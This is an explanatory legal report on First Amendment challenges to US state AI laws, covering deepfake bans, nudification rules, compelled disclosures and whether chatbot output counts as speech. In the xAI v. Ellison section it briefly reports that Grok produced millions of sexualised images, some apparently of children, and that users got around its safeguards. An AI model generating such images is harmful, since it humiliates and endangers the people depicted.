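# How First Amendment lawsuits limit US state AI laws

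## How a free-speech claim can block a state AI law

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Its text names only Congress, but the Supreme Court has applied it to the states for about a century, and companies can invoke it as well as people. State legislatures have recently passed laws that ban certain AI-made images and videos, require developers to publish facts about their models, or require labels on synthetic media. Many of these laws restrict or compel speech. A company, satirist or trade group that objects can sue in federal court. If the judge thinks the law probably violates the First Amendment, the judge can stop the state from enforcing it, often before the state has enforced it against anyone.

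### Preemption and de facto preemption

State law usually gives way to national policy through preemption, in which a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it or falls within a field it occupies. Preemption always requires a federal law, and it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above state law. Congress can expressly override state law in a statute. A court can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it left the states no room.

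De facto preemption occurs when court rulings or the threat of lawsuits block or deter state laws, without a federal statute that overrides them. The term comes from observers of AI policy and is not a legal doctrine that judges apply. These observers mean that a company gets roughly the same result as it would from a federal override if it wins a court order against a state AI law, or if its threat to sue persuades legislators to drop a bill.

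The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes litigation over a Texas child-safety law in which courts used both routes. The law required online platforms to filter out material that promotes self-harm, substance abuse and bullying, among other things. A trial judge blocked the filtering rule on First Amendment grounds. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, found that federal law preempted the rule and kept it blocked, so it did not rule on the First Amendment claim.

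The two rulings had the same effect for the platforms, but their consequences for legislators are quite different. Congress can undo preemption by amending its own statute, but it cannot undo a First Amendment ruling, and a federal law with the same wording would fail for the same reason. However, a free-speech ruling concerns one law as written, so the state can try again with a narrower text. Redrafting does not help a state if Congress has preempted the whole field.

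### The course of a typical suit

A developer that thinks a state AI law violates the First Amendment can challenge it in federal court before being fined, if it can show a credible threat of enforcement. It could instead ignore the law and raise the First Amendment as a defence when the fines arrive, but few companies want to run that risk. The developer sues the attorney general because the state itself is generally immune from suit in federal court, while the official who would enforce the law is not. This is why many of these cases are named after Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, or Ken Paxton of Texas.

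A full trial can take years, so the company also asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) it must establish four things:

- it is likely to win the case in the end;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships tips in its favour;
- the order would serve the public interest.

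In free-speech cases, challengers who meet the first requirement tend to meet the others too. The Supreme Court treats even a short loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm, and judges see little public interest in enforcing a law that is probably unconstitutional. But a challenger who is likely to win can still be denied interim relief. When platforms asked the Supreme Court to restore an injunction against a Mississippi law on minors' social media accounts, the Court refused without giving reasons, and the law stayed in force. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the challengers were likely to succeed on the First Amendment question but had not met the standard for interim relief, as the Congressional Research Service reports.

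In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. One developer's victory therefore does not by itself protect its competitors. But a trade association can sue on behalf of its members, and an appeals court's reasoning binds the trial judges below it in later cases.

### Facial and as-applied challenges

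The company must also decide how much of the law to challenge. An as-applied challenge contests the law's use against one party. A facial challenge claims that the law is invalid in general, so a win would have a broader effect, but such challenges have become harder to win since 2024.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) arose from Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label their users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, brought facial challenges to both laws, asking the courts to strike them down entirely. One appeals court sided with NetChoice, the other with Texas, and the Supreme Court threw out both judgments. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the lower courts had treated the laws as if they covered only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. A court hearing a facial challenge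 must first work out everything the law covers, then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment. It can strike down the whole law only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The lower courts had not worked out, for example, how the laws affected direct messages, Gmail's filtering of incoming mail or customer reviews on Etsy, though some justices raised such questions at oral argument.

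This is the easier version of the rule. Outside free speech, a facial challenger normally has to show that the law has no valid application. Challengers have still lost some rulings under the *Moody* version. The Fifth Circuit (2025) vacated an earlier injunction against the same Mississippi law because the trial judge had not done the factual analysis. NetChoice also lost a facial challenge to an Ohio law on parental consent, where one of the two judges in the majority relied on NetChoice's thin record and the other thought the law constitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring in *Moody*, would end facial challenges altogether, on the ground that federal courts may decide only the dispute between the parties in front of them.

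The rule is harder to satisfy for some AI laws than for others. When a statute requires the same short disclosure from every developer, a challenger has few applications to assess. A ban on "deceptive" synthetic media might cover fraud, campaign advertisements and jokes, and a challenger seeking to strike down the entire ban has to show how much of each it covers.

### Restricting speech and compelling it

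Some AI laws forbid speech and others require it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, sorted state bills this way in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*. A failed North Dakota bill would have made it a crime to produce or possess a deepfake without the consent of the person shown. A deepfake is realistic image, audio or video, made or altered by software, that shows something that did not happen. A Washington bill would have required AI providers to embed a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. FIRE opposed both bills, arguing that existing law already covers fraud and defamation and that the exceptions that let governments compel speech do not extend to blanket labelling.

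When a law restricts speech, the court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A content-based law must normally pass the hardest test, while a content-neutral law faces a milder one. States have more freedom to restrict a few historically unprotected categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity. Courts initially treat a law that compels a person or company to speak as content-based, because it dictates the content of what they say. The main exception to the hardest test for these laws is for commercial speech, which proposes a sale or is closely tied to one.

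### Whose speech is an AI output?

A free-speech claim can block a law only if the law affects someone's speech, and usually it plainly does. The satirist in *Kohls v. Bonta* made political videos with AI tools, X Corp. objected in *X Corp. v. Bonta* to reports it would have had to write, and the AI developer xAI objected in *xAI v. Bonta* to publishing facts about its training data. In each case, a person or company was speaking or refusing to speak. It is harder to say whose speech is affected when a law controls what a chatbot tells its user, because the words might count as the user's speech, the developer's, or nobody's.

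The Supreme Court has come closest to an answer in *Moody*. Kagan held that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, even if it uses algorithms to apply those standards. In a footnote, she declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Four other justices raised AI directly, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, collected the passages in *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, asked whether decisions that even the programmers cannot explain are as expressive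 as human ones.

Judge Anne Conway, a trial judge in Florida, took up Barrett's question in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, had killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. The defendants moved to dismiss, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but it still had to show that the output was speech. She found that the company had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how a chatbot, like them, expresses ideas. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage and let most of the claims go ahead.

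The law professor Eric Goldman, in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this plainly wrong. Goldman argued that stringing words together is speech, and that the only open question is who the speaker was. Goldman also suggested that the company relied on its users' rights because calling the chatbot's words its own would have made it harder to deny being their publisher in, for example, a defamation suit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the court that outputs reflect the expressive choices of developers and users. It warned that without protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about officials who would distort the public's view of past and present by controlling what AI systems may tell people.

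Garcia's lawyers answered that speech needs a speaker who means something by it, and that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, builds on the footnote in *Moody* to argue that chatbots mostly respond to what users type, so they work more like tools than speakers and deserve weaker protection. That reads a lot into the footnote, which left a question open and concerned the ranking of other people's posts. A chatbot composes new sentences, and its developer has usually trained it to prefer some answers over others, which looks closer to the editorial standards that *Moody* protected. But the developer does not choose each sentence and may not foresee what the chatbot will say.

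The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and a trial judge's refusal to decide a question early does not bind other judges. A Georgia court had meanwhile taken a different approach in a radio host's suit over a false story that ChatGPT had generated. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the court applied ordinary defamation rules as though the output were a publisher's speech, including the constitutional rule that protects publishers when public figures sue them. OpenAI won. A state that wants to regulate chatbot answers can cite *Garcia*, but it would be rash to draft a statute that assumes the answers are nobody's speech.

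### The three tests

**Strict scrutiny** applies to most content-based laws, and laws seldom survive it. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which in practice means that no less restrictive option would work. The usual modern citation is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). An Arizona town let political signs be larger and stay up longer than a small church's signs directing people to its services. The rules depended on what a sign said, so the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck them down.

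**The Central Hudson test** governs restrictions on commercial speech. In the 1970s, New York's utility regulator tried to save energy by banning electric companies from promoting electricity use in advertisements, and Central Hudson Gas & Electric sued. Under the test the Supreme Court set in its 1980 decision, a court first checks whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. If so, the government must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. New York's ban served a substantial interest in saving energy, but it failed the last requirement because it also blocked advertisements for equipment that would have used electricity more efficiently.

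**The Zauderer test** is the lenient test for disclosures that a law compels in commerce. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but omitted that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's discipline of Zauderer for the omission. A business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its own terms, so the state may require a disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

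For three decades, the word "uncontroversial" in that sentence rarely mattered. That changed with *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court added that it was not casting doubt on familiar health and safety warnings. Challengers have still argued that such warnings are controversial, with mixed results in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) show in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. In 2019 the Ninth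 Circuit upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones because it did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. Later rulings blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. On that reasoning, a fact can be controversial without being political, which makes it harder to defend any law that requires developers to describe the dangers of AI.

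A second dispute is over which state interests count. The advertisement in *Zauderer* was misleading, and Thomas's concurrence in *Moody* describes the test as covering disclosures related to preventing consumer deception. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe it as covering any substantial government interest, and many courts have applied it that way to disclosures such as cigarette warnings, the country of origin on meat labels and companies' reasons for buying back their own shares. Some judges and businesses would limit the test to correcting misleading commercial speech, the only setting in which the Supreme Court has used it to uphold a law. Sokhansanj and Arnold call that view a minority position. Thomas wants the Court to reconsider the test itself because he doubts that forcing a business to speak is much less serious than silencing it.

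Most AI disclosure laws aim to tell the public how companies build their systems and what could go wrong, and few respond to misleading advertising. If courts adopt the narrow reading, a state defending such a law would have to satisfy at least the Central Hudson test, or strict scrutiny if the court decides that the disclosure is not commercial speech.

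## Laws against deepfakes

Most laws against deepfakes restrict speech, though some allow deepfakes that carry a label. Challengers have had the most success against laws about election deepfakes. The leading case is *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal trial judge in Sacramento blocked two California laws, one because it violated the First Amendment and the other because a federal statute preempted it.

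### The Harris parody and California's response

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". On 26 July 2024 he posted a mock advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. An imitation of her voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire" and as the pupil of a "deep state puppet". The title included the word "parody". Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video that day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, California Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. The legislature then passed two bills on deceptive election media. Newsom signed them on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California recounts these events in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*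 (2024).

The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute election content. For 120 days before an election, it barred them from knowingly and maliciously distributing "materially deceptive" media that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Media was materially deceptive if someone had digitally created or altered it and a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. Similar rules, which continued for 60 days after the election, covered fake depictions of election officials, elected officials and voting machines if the depictions could undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received the media could sue the distributor for damages.

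The second law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other content as fake during set periods around an election, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

Mendez issued a preliminary injunction against nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024. Kohls's lawyers note in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* that California did not appeal. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X Corp. filed separate suits, which the court combined with Kohls's. In August 2025 Mendez ruled for the challengers on both laws without a trial.

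### Why the ban on deceptive election media failed

California argued that AB 2839 punished only harmful lies. The main precedent against this argument was *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. No opinion had a majority, but six justices agreed that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Governments can still punish lies that do particular kinds of harm, as in fraud, perjury and defamation.

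Mendez found that AB 2839 went well beyond those categories. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, but AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". The harm could be to a candidate's "electoral prospects", which defamation law does not protect. AB 2839 also let every recipient of the video sue, while defamation law allows only the person defamed to do so.

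In 2024 Mendez also cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the idea that the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies about the government. This is true of the government as an institution, but under *Sullivan* an official can recover damages for a defamatory statement that the speaker knew was false. The main provision of AB 2839 concerned lies about particular candidates, so *Sullivan* helped Kohls less than Mendez implied. Mendez dropped the argument in his final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

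AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to media about candidates, officials and voting. Mendez found that it also discriminated by viewpoint, because it could prohibit a fake video that made a candidate look worse but not one that made the same candidate look better. The law also favoured some speakers, since broadcasters and candidates depicting themselves could use a disclaimer while most other people faced a ban. Both parties agreed that the law had to survive at least strict scrutiny.

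California met the first half of that test. Mendez agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that deepfakes threaten them. The state's evidence included robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that used a voice that sounded like President Biden's to tell people not to vote. Its expert testified that political deepfakes are memorable and spread too fast for governments to counteract.

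The law failed the second half because the state had not shown that milder measures would not work. Candidates could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could fund public education about AI, and other people could answer a fake with the truth. Kohls's side offered expert evidence that X's Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to posts, and xAI's chatbot Grok were already checking facts at scale. Mendez also suggested ways to narrow the law:

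- cover only lies that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation;
- cover only checkable falsehoods about voting itself, such as the date or place;
- let only candidates sue, and only when unprotected false speech has actually harmed them.

This reasoning is weakest when there is little time to reply. In 2024 Mendez quoted a 1927 opinion in which Justice Louis Brandeis recommended more speech as the remedy, but only "if there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood". California argued that there often isn't time. A correction that arrives after the polls close doesn't help a voter who stayed at home. But AB 2839 applied from four months before an election, when there is plenty of time to reply, and it covered far more than last-minute lies about voting. The New Hampshire calls support the narrower laws that Mendez described much better than they support AB 2839,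 which also covered Kohls's video.

California also relied on the *Moody* rule for facial challenges, because AB 2839 had some valid applications, such as to defamatory deepfakes. Mendez answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it, so the valid applications could not save it. He added that the invalid applications would regularly outweigh the valid ones anyway. If other judges accept his point about viewpoint discrimination, a facial challenge to a deepfake law that punishes only unflattering fakes becomes much easier than *Moody* suggests.

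He held separately that the law was too vague. A fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might please the candidate's base and repel other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not take a position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody.

### A label on a joke

AB 2839 exempted satire and parody if the creator labelled them as manipulated. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text in the video.

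If a satirist makes a 30-second widescreen video with the title "VOTE HARRIS" across the full width of the frame, the satirist must add "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" in letters of the same size and keep it there for all 30 seconds. That label would take about seven lines, more than the frame can hold. Kohls complained that the label would cover the whole picture in his own video, too.

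Mendez treated the label as compelled speech. He found that the lenient *Zauderer* test for commercial disclosures did not apply because Kohls was not selling anything, and that the label was too burdensome to pass it anyway. Mendez cited a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision against a San Francisco warning that would have taken up a fifth of an advertisement. He wrote in 2025 that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

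The rule for audio-only recordings was less strict. It required a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end, and every two minutes in between, so a 30-second clip would need only two. In 2024 Mendez considered this reasonable and left it in force, although neither side had specifically raised it. In 2025 he blocked it too, because it appeared in the part of the law about candidates who make deepfakes of themselves, and California had not shown why those recordings needed a notice more than recordings made by anyone else.

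The state offered to save the satire label by dropping the size requirement, but Mendez refused because, with the ban gone, the law would require a label on jokes but not on serious attempts to deceive voters. A state could meet that objection by requiring a short notice on all deceptive election media, but on his reasoning the notice would still face strict scrutiny wherever the speech was not commercial.

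A separate California rule requires candidates and political action committees to disclose when they use AI to create or substantially alter an advertisement. That rule remained law after the first injunction (Los Angeles Times, 2024). It is probably easier to defend, because courts usually review campaign-finance disclosures under "exacting scrutiny", a demanding test but milder than strict scrutiny. Mendez said that satire was too different from campaign finance for that test to apply. He also doubted that it would apply to compelled statements even in campaign finance, so a court could still strike down the rule for committees.

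### AB 2655 and Section 230

Kohls needed the First Amendment because he was legally responsible for videos he had made himself. The platforms had another defence in Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from most liability for what their users post and preempts inconsistent state law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests entirely on that statute, and Mendez did not decide the platforms' First Amendment claims.

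The two rulings differ in whom they protect. The AB 2655 injunction covers only X Corp. and Rumble. California then promised, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The AB 2839 injunction protects only the named plaintiffs: Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, another creator of political humour. The order does not stop California from enforcing AB 2839 against other satirists, who would have to go to court themselves and cite Mendez's reasoning.

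California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the dispute is over AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The opposing filings include Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). If the court vacates the AB 2655 judgment, California's promise also ends.

### Election deepfakes in other states

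Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 resembled California's law. It banned "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or changing how people voted. The Babylon Bee sued, and Judge Shanlyn Park also struck down this law in January 2026, holding that it restricted political speech according to content and speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Montana's 2025 statute requires a disclaimer on certain AI-generated depictions of a candidate or party run within 60 days of an election, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). It covers depictions intended to injure the candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter.

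The challengers were a political committee, Accountability in State Government, and its treasurer Dan Bartel, a former legislator. They had mailed voters AI-made pictures of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to symbolise bills the candidates had supported. Another mailer criticised a vote to raise fuel tax by showing a candidate getting ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes the mailers and notes that violations can lead to criminal prosecution and civil penalties.

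Three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator, who opened an investigation. The day before the court hearing in August 2026, the regulator decided that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints. Judge Susan Watters did not accept that this ended the case, and on 16 September she granted a preliminary injunction. Her reasoning, as summarised in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, was close to Mendez's. She found that the state's interest was compelling, but that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored to that interest. Citing *Trump v. CASA*, she limited the order to the plaintiffs. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that the order allowed the plaintiffs to run advertisements they had planned for the general election.

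Minnesota's election law is still enforceable, and it is in some ways harsher than the others. Since 2023, the law has made it a crime to distribute a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown, if the aim is to influence the result. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged it. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction because Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The challenge continues, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law, but Challenge Goes On* (2026).

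X Corp. sued over the same law and also lost an early round. *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) reports that a trial judge refused to rule in X's favour because the company had not shown that the law could harm it. Minnesota has kept its law because of the timing of one challenge and X's failure to show harm in the other. Neither ruling is evidence that the law would survive the scrutiny that Mendez, Park and Watters applied.

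### Sexual deepfakes and *xAI v. Ellison*

A second Minnesota law, HF 1606, deals with "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on 1 August 2026.

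Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July, and the state has won an early ruling. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after X introduced a new editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

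xAI's main argument is overbreadth, meaning that the law forbids too much lawful expression along with the harmful images. The company says that it could cover pictures of shirtless men or harmless pictures of people in swimwear, according to TechSpot. Minnesota replied that xAI had brought a facial challenge and had in effect conceded that the law has many valid applications. The company had not come close to showing that the invalid ones outweighed them, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) told the court. The shirtless men matter only if courts read "intimate part" broadly, and a narrow reading would remove much of the problem.

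The second objection is to strict liability, under which a company can owe a penalty even if it tried to prevent the image. xAI says that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudification, and the company has begun suing users it accuses of getting around them. It calculates that it would owe $50 billion if users made 100,000 prohibited images. A developer facing that risk might also block lawful images or switch off image editing in the state. Minnesota would have to answer that the developer is best placed to stop the images, and that a duty only to try would be easy to evade.

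*Kohls* is an imperfect guide to these questions. Mendez was protecting political satire, which is near the centre of what the First Amendment covers, and he could point to counter-speech as an alternative. Counter-speech does little for someone in a fake nude picture, because the picture is humiliating even when viewers know it is fake. Minnesota also has a strong interest in stopping sexual images of children. But HF 1606 regulates the tool that makes an image, whether or not anyone shares the image, so the state has to justify going further than a ban on distribution.

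Judge Donovan Frank twice declined to block the law, without resolving any of this. On 31 July he refused emergency relief because xAI had asked for it nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the law had already led to changes in Grok in Minnesota before that ruling.

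xAI appealed at once and disputed that it had delayed. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction while the appeal continues, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). News reports described the law as on hold, although xAI had originally asked the trial court only to bar enforcement against itself, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) records.

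Courts normally grant an injunction pending appeal only to a party with a serious chance of winning, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota. It is also hard to reconcile with the same court's February ruling that delay was enough to deny Franson's request, though she had waited 16 months and xAI less than three. The court gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges doubted the law itself or only Frank's view of the delay.

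## Laws that require companies to disclose information

A disclosure mandate is a law that requires a company to publish, label or report specified information. How strictly a court reviews a mandate usually depends on whether the required statement counts as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit has recently tended to allow laws that require facts about a company's own products and operations, and to block laws that require its opinions on disputed subjects. Those facts and opinions are often hard to separate, and the court first had to separate them in cases about social media.

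### Reports on content moderation and risks to children

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies with revenue of at least $100 million a year to post their terms of service and send the attorney general a report twice a year. They had to report whether and how their terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. They also had to describe their policies on each topic and say how many posts they had flagged and removed. A company that left out required information could owe $15,000 per violation per day.

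X Corp. sued in September 2023, and Judge William Shubb refused a preliminary injunction that December. He acknowledged that the reports did not easily qualify as commercial speech, since they were not advertisements and platforms had no economic motive to write them. He still applied the lenient *Zauderer* test, following two appeals courts that had used it for moderation disclosures in Texas and Florida. Shubb reasoned that a company states a fact when it discloses an existing policy, even if the policy concerns a controversial issue.

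The Ninth Circuit reversed the district court in September 2024. Judge Milan Smith wrote in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that the Texas and Florida laws required platforms to explain how they moderated posts in general, without naming topics. California's AB 587 required companies to restate their practices in the state's categories. A platform would have to reveal, for example, whether it considered posts about election fraud to be misinformation. Smith accepted that existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but he distinguished them from a company's opinions about those terms.

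California argued that the law only made a product more transparent. Smith answered that a disclosure is not commercial speech just because customers would find it useful. Some customers would like to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, but nobody would say that a law requiring the platform to disclose them regulates commercial speech.

The reporting requirement therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that it could. Smith suggested that the state could have asked whether a company moderates a category without asking it to define the category, or could have asked for a sample of removed posts, but he did not guarantee that either version would be constitutional. He also allowed a facial challenge despite *Moody*, because the law required every covered company to answer the same questions.

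Smith's reasoning is more persuasive for the definitions than for the statistics, because the number of posts a platform removed last quarter is a fact. The requirement to report statistics failed along with the requirement to report definitions because companies had to sort the statistics into the same contested categories. A state that asked only for totals would therefore have a stronger case.

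The duty to post terms of service remained in force because X had not appealed that part. Smith did not decide whether the state could require companies to describe their automated moderation and how they handle users' complaints. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions on the listed topics.

A month before the *X Corp.* ruling, the Ninth Circuit decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which concerned a California law on children's use of online services. The law required businesses to report the risks their services posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court did not consider these reports commercial speech, because a business would have to give its opinion on what content is harmful. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the reports were confidential and the attorney general could see them only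 on request. A state therefore cannot avoid the First Amendment just by having companies report to an official instead of the public.

New York has done better in court with a law much like AB 587. Its Stop Hiding Hate Act requires platforms to disclose how they monitor the same five topics. X also sued over this law, arguing that it penalised the company unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech". Judge John Cronan in Manhattan dismissed the suit on 26 August 2026 (Stempel, 2026).

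Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind New York's federal courts, which belong to the Second Circuit. A judge who applied strict scrutiny could hardly have dismissed the First Amendment claim so early, because the state would normally need evidence to prove that its law was narrowly tailored. Cronan therefore presumably saw the reports much as Shubb had, as descriptions of a platform's existing policies. On that view, a report is still a description even if the state chooses its topics. If the Second Circuit agrees with Cronan, it will disagree with the Ninth Circuit about nearly identical laws, which is a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case.

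### Emissions figures and climate predictions

The Ninth Circuit has treated more than advertisements as commercial speech. *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report on their prices. The panel classed the reports as commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular products on the market.

The court went further on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge by business groups to two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California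 SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

SB 253 divides emissions into three "scopes". For a supermarket chain, Scope 1 includes the exhaust from its own trucks, Scope 2 the emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 the emissions of the farms that supply it. The court let California require the Scope 1 and 2 figures. It found the Scope 3 rule and the whole of SB 261 likely unconstitutional.

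Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. High emissions may signal lower returns, so the figures "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). No company had to accept blame for climate change or endorse the state's policy. Nguyen then applied the intermediate test and concluded that California had substantial interests in informing investors and reducing emissions. Studies had found that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting of this kind.

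California had also argued that the figures would correct misleading environmental claims. Nguyen rejected this because the evidence did not show that companies routinely misled people when discussing climate change, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The state won on Scope 1 and 2 anyway, and Nguyen did not need to decide whether *Zauderer* applied. States with AI disclosure laws could lose the argument over *Zauderer* and still win the case.

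The Scope 3 requirement failed because the figures describe what other businesses do. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers and contractors or estimate it from industry averages, and Nguyen doubted that either method was accurate enough. She also thought the figures were too remote from investors' decisions to count as commercial speech, so the requirement faced strict scrutiny. California had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, and it could have used voluntary reports or made its own estimates instead.

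Like Scope 3 emissions, Scope 2 emissions are released by someone other than the reporting company, usually a power company. But a supermarket can read its own electricity meter, while it may have no idea how much diesel a supplier's tractors burn. The distinction between the two scopes makes more sense if it depends on what a company can reliably know about its own activities rather than on who emits the gas.

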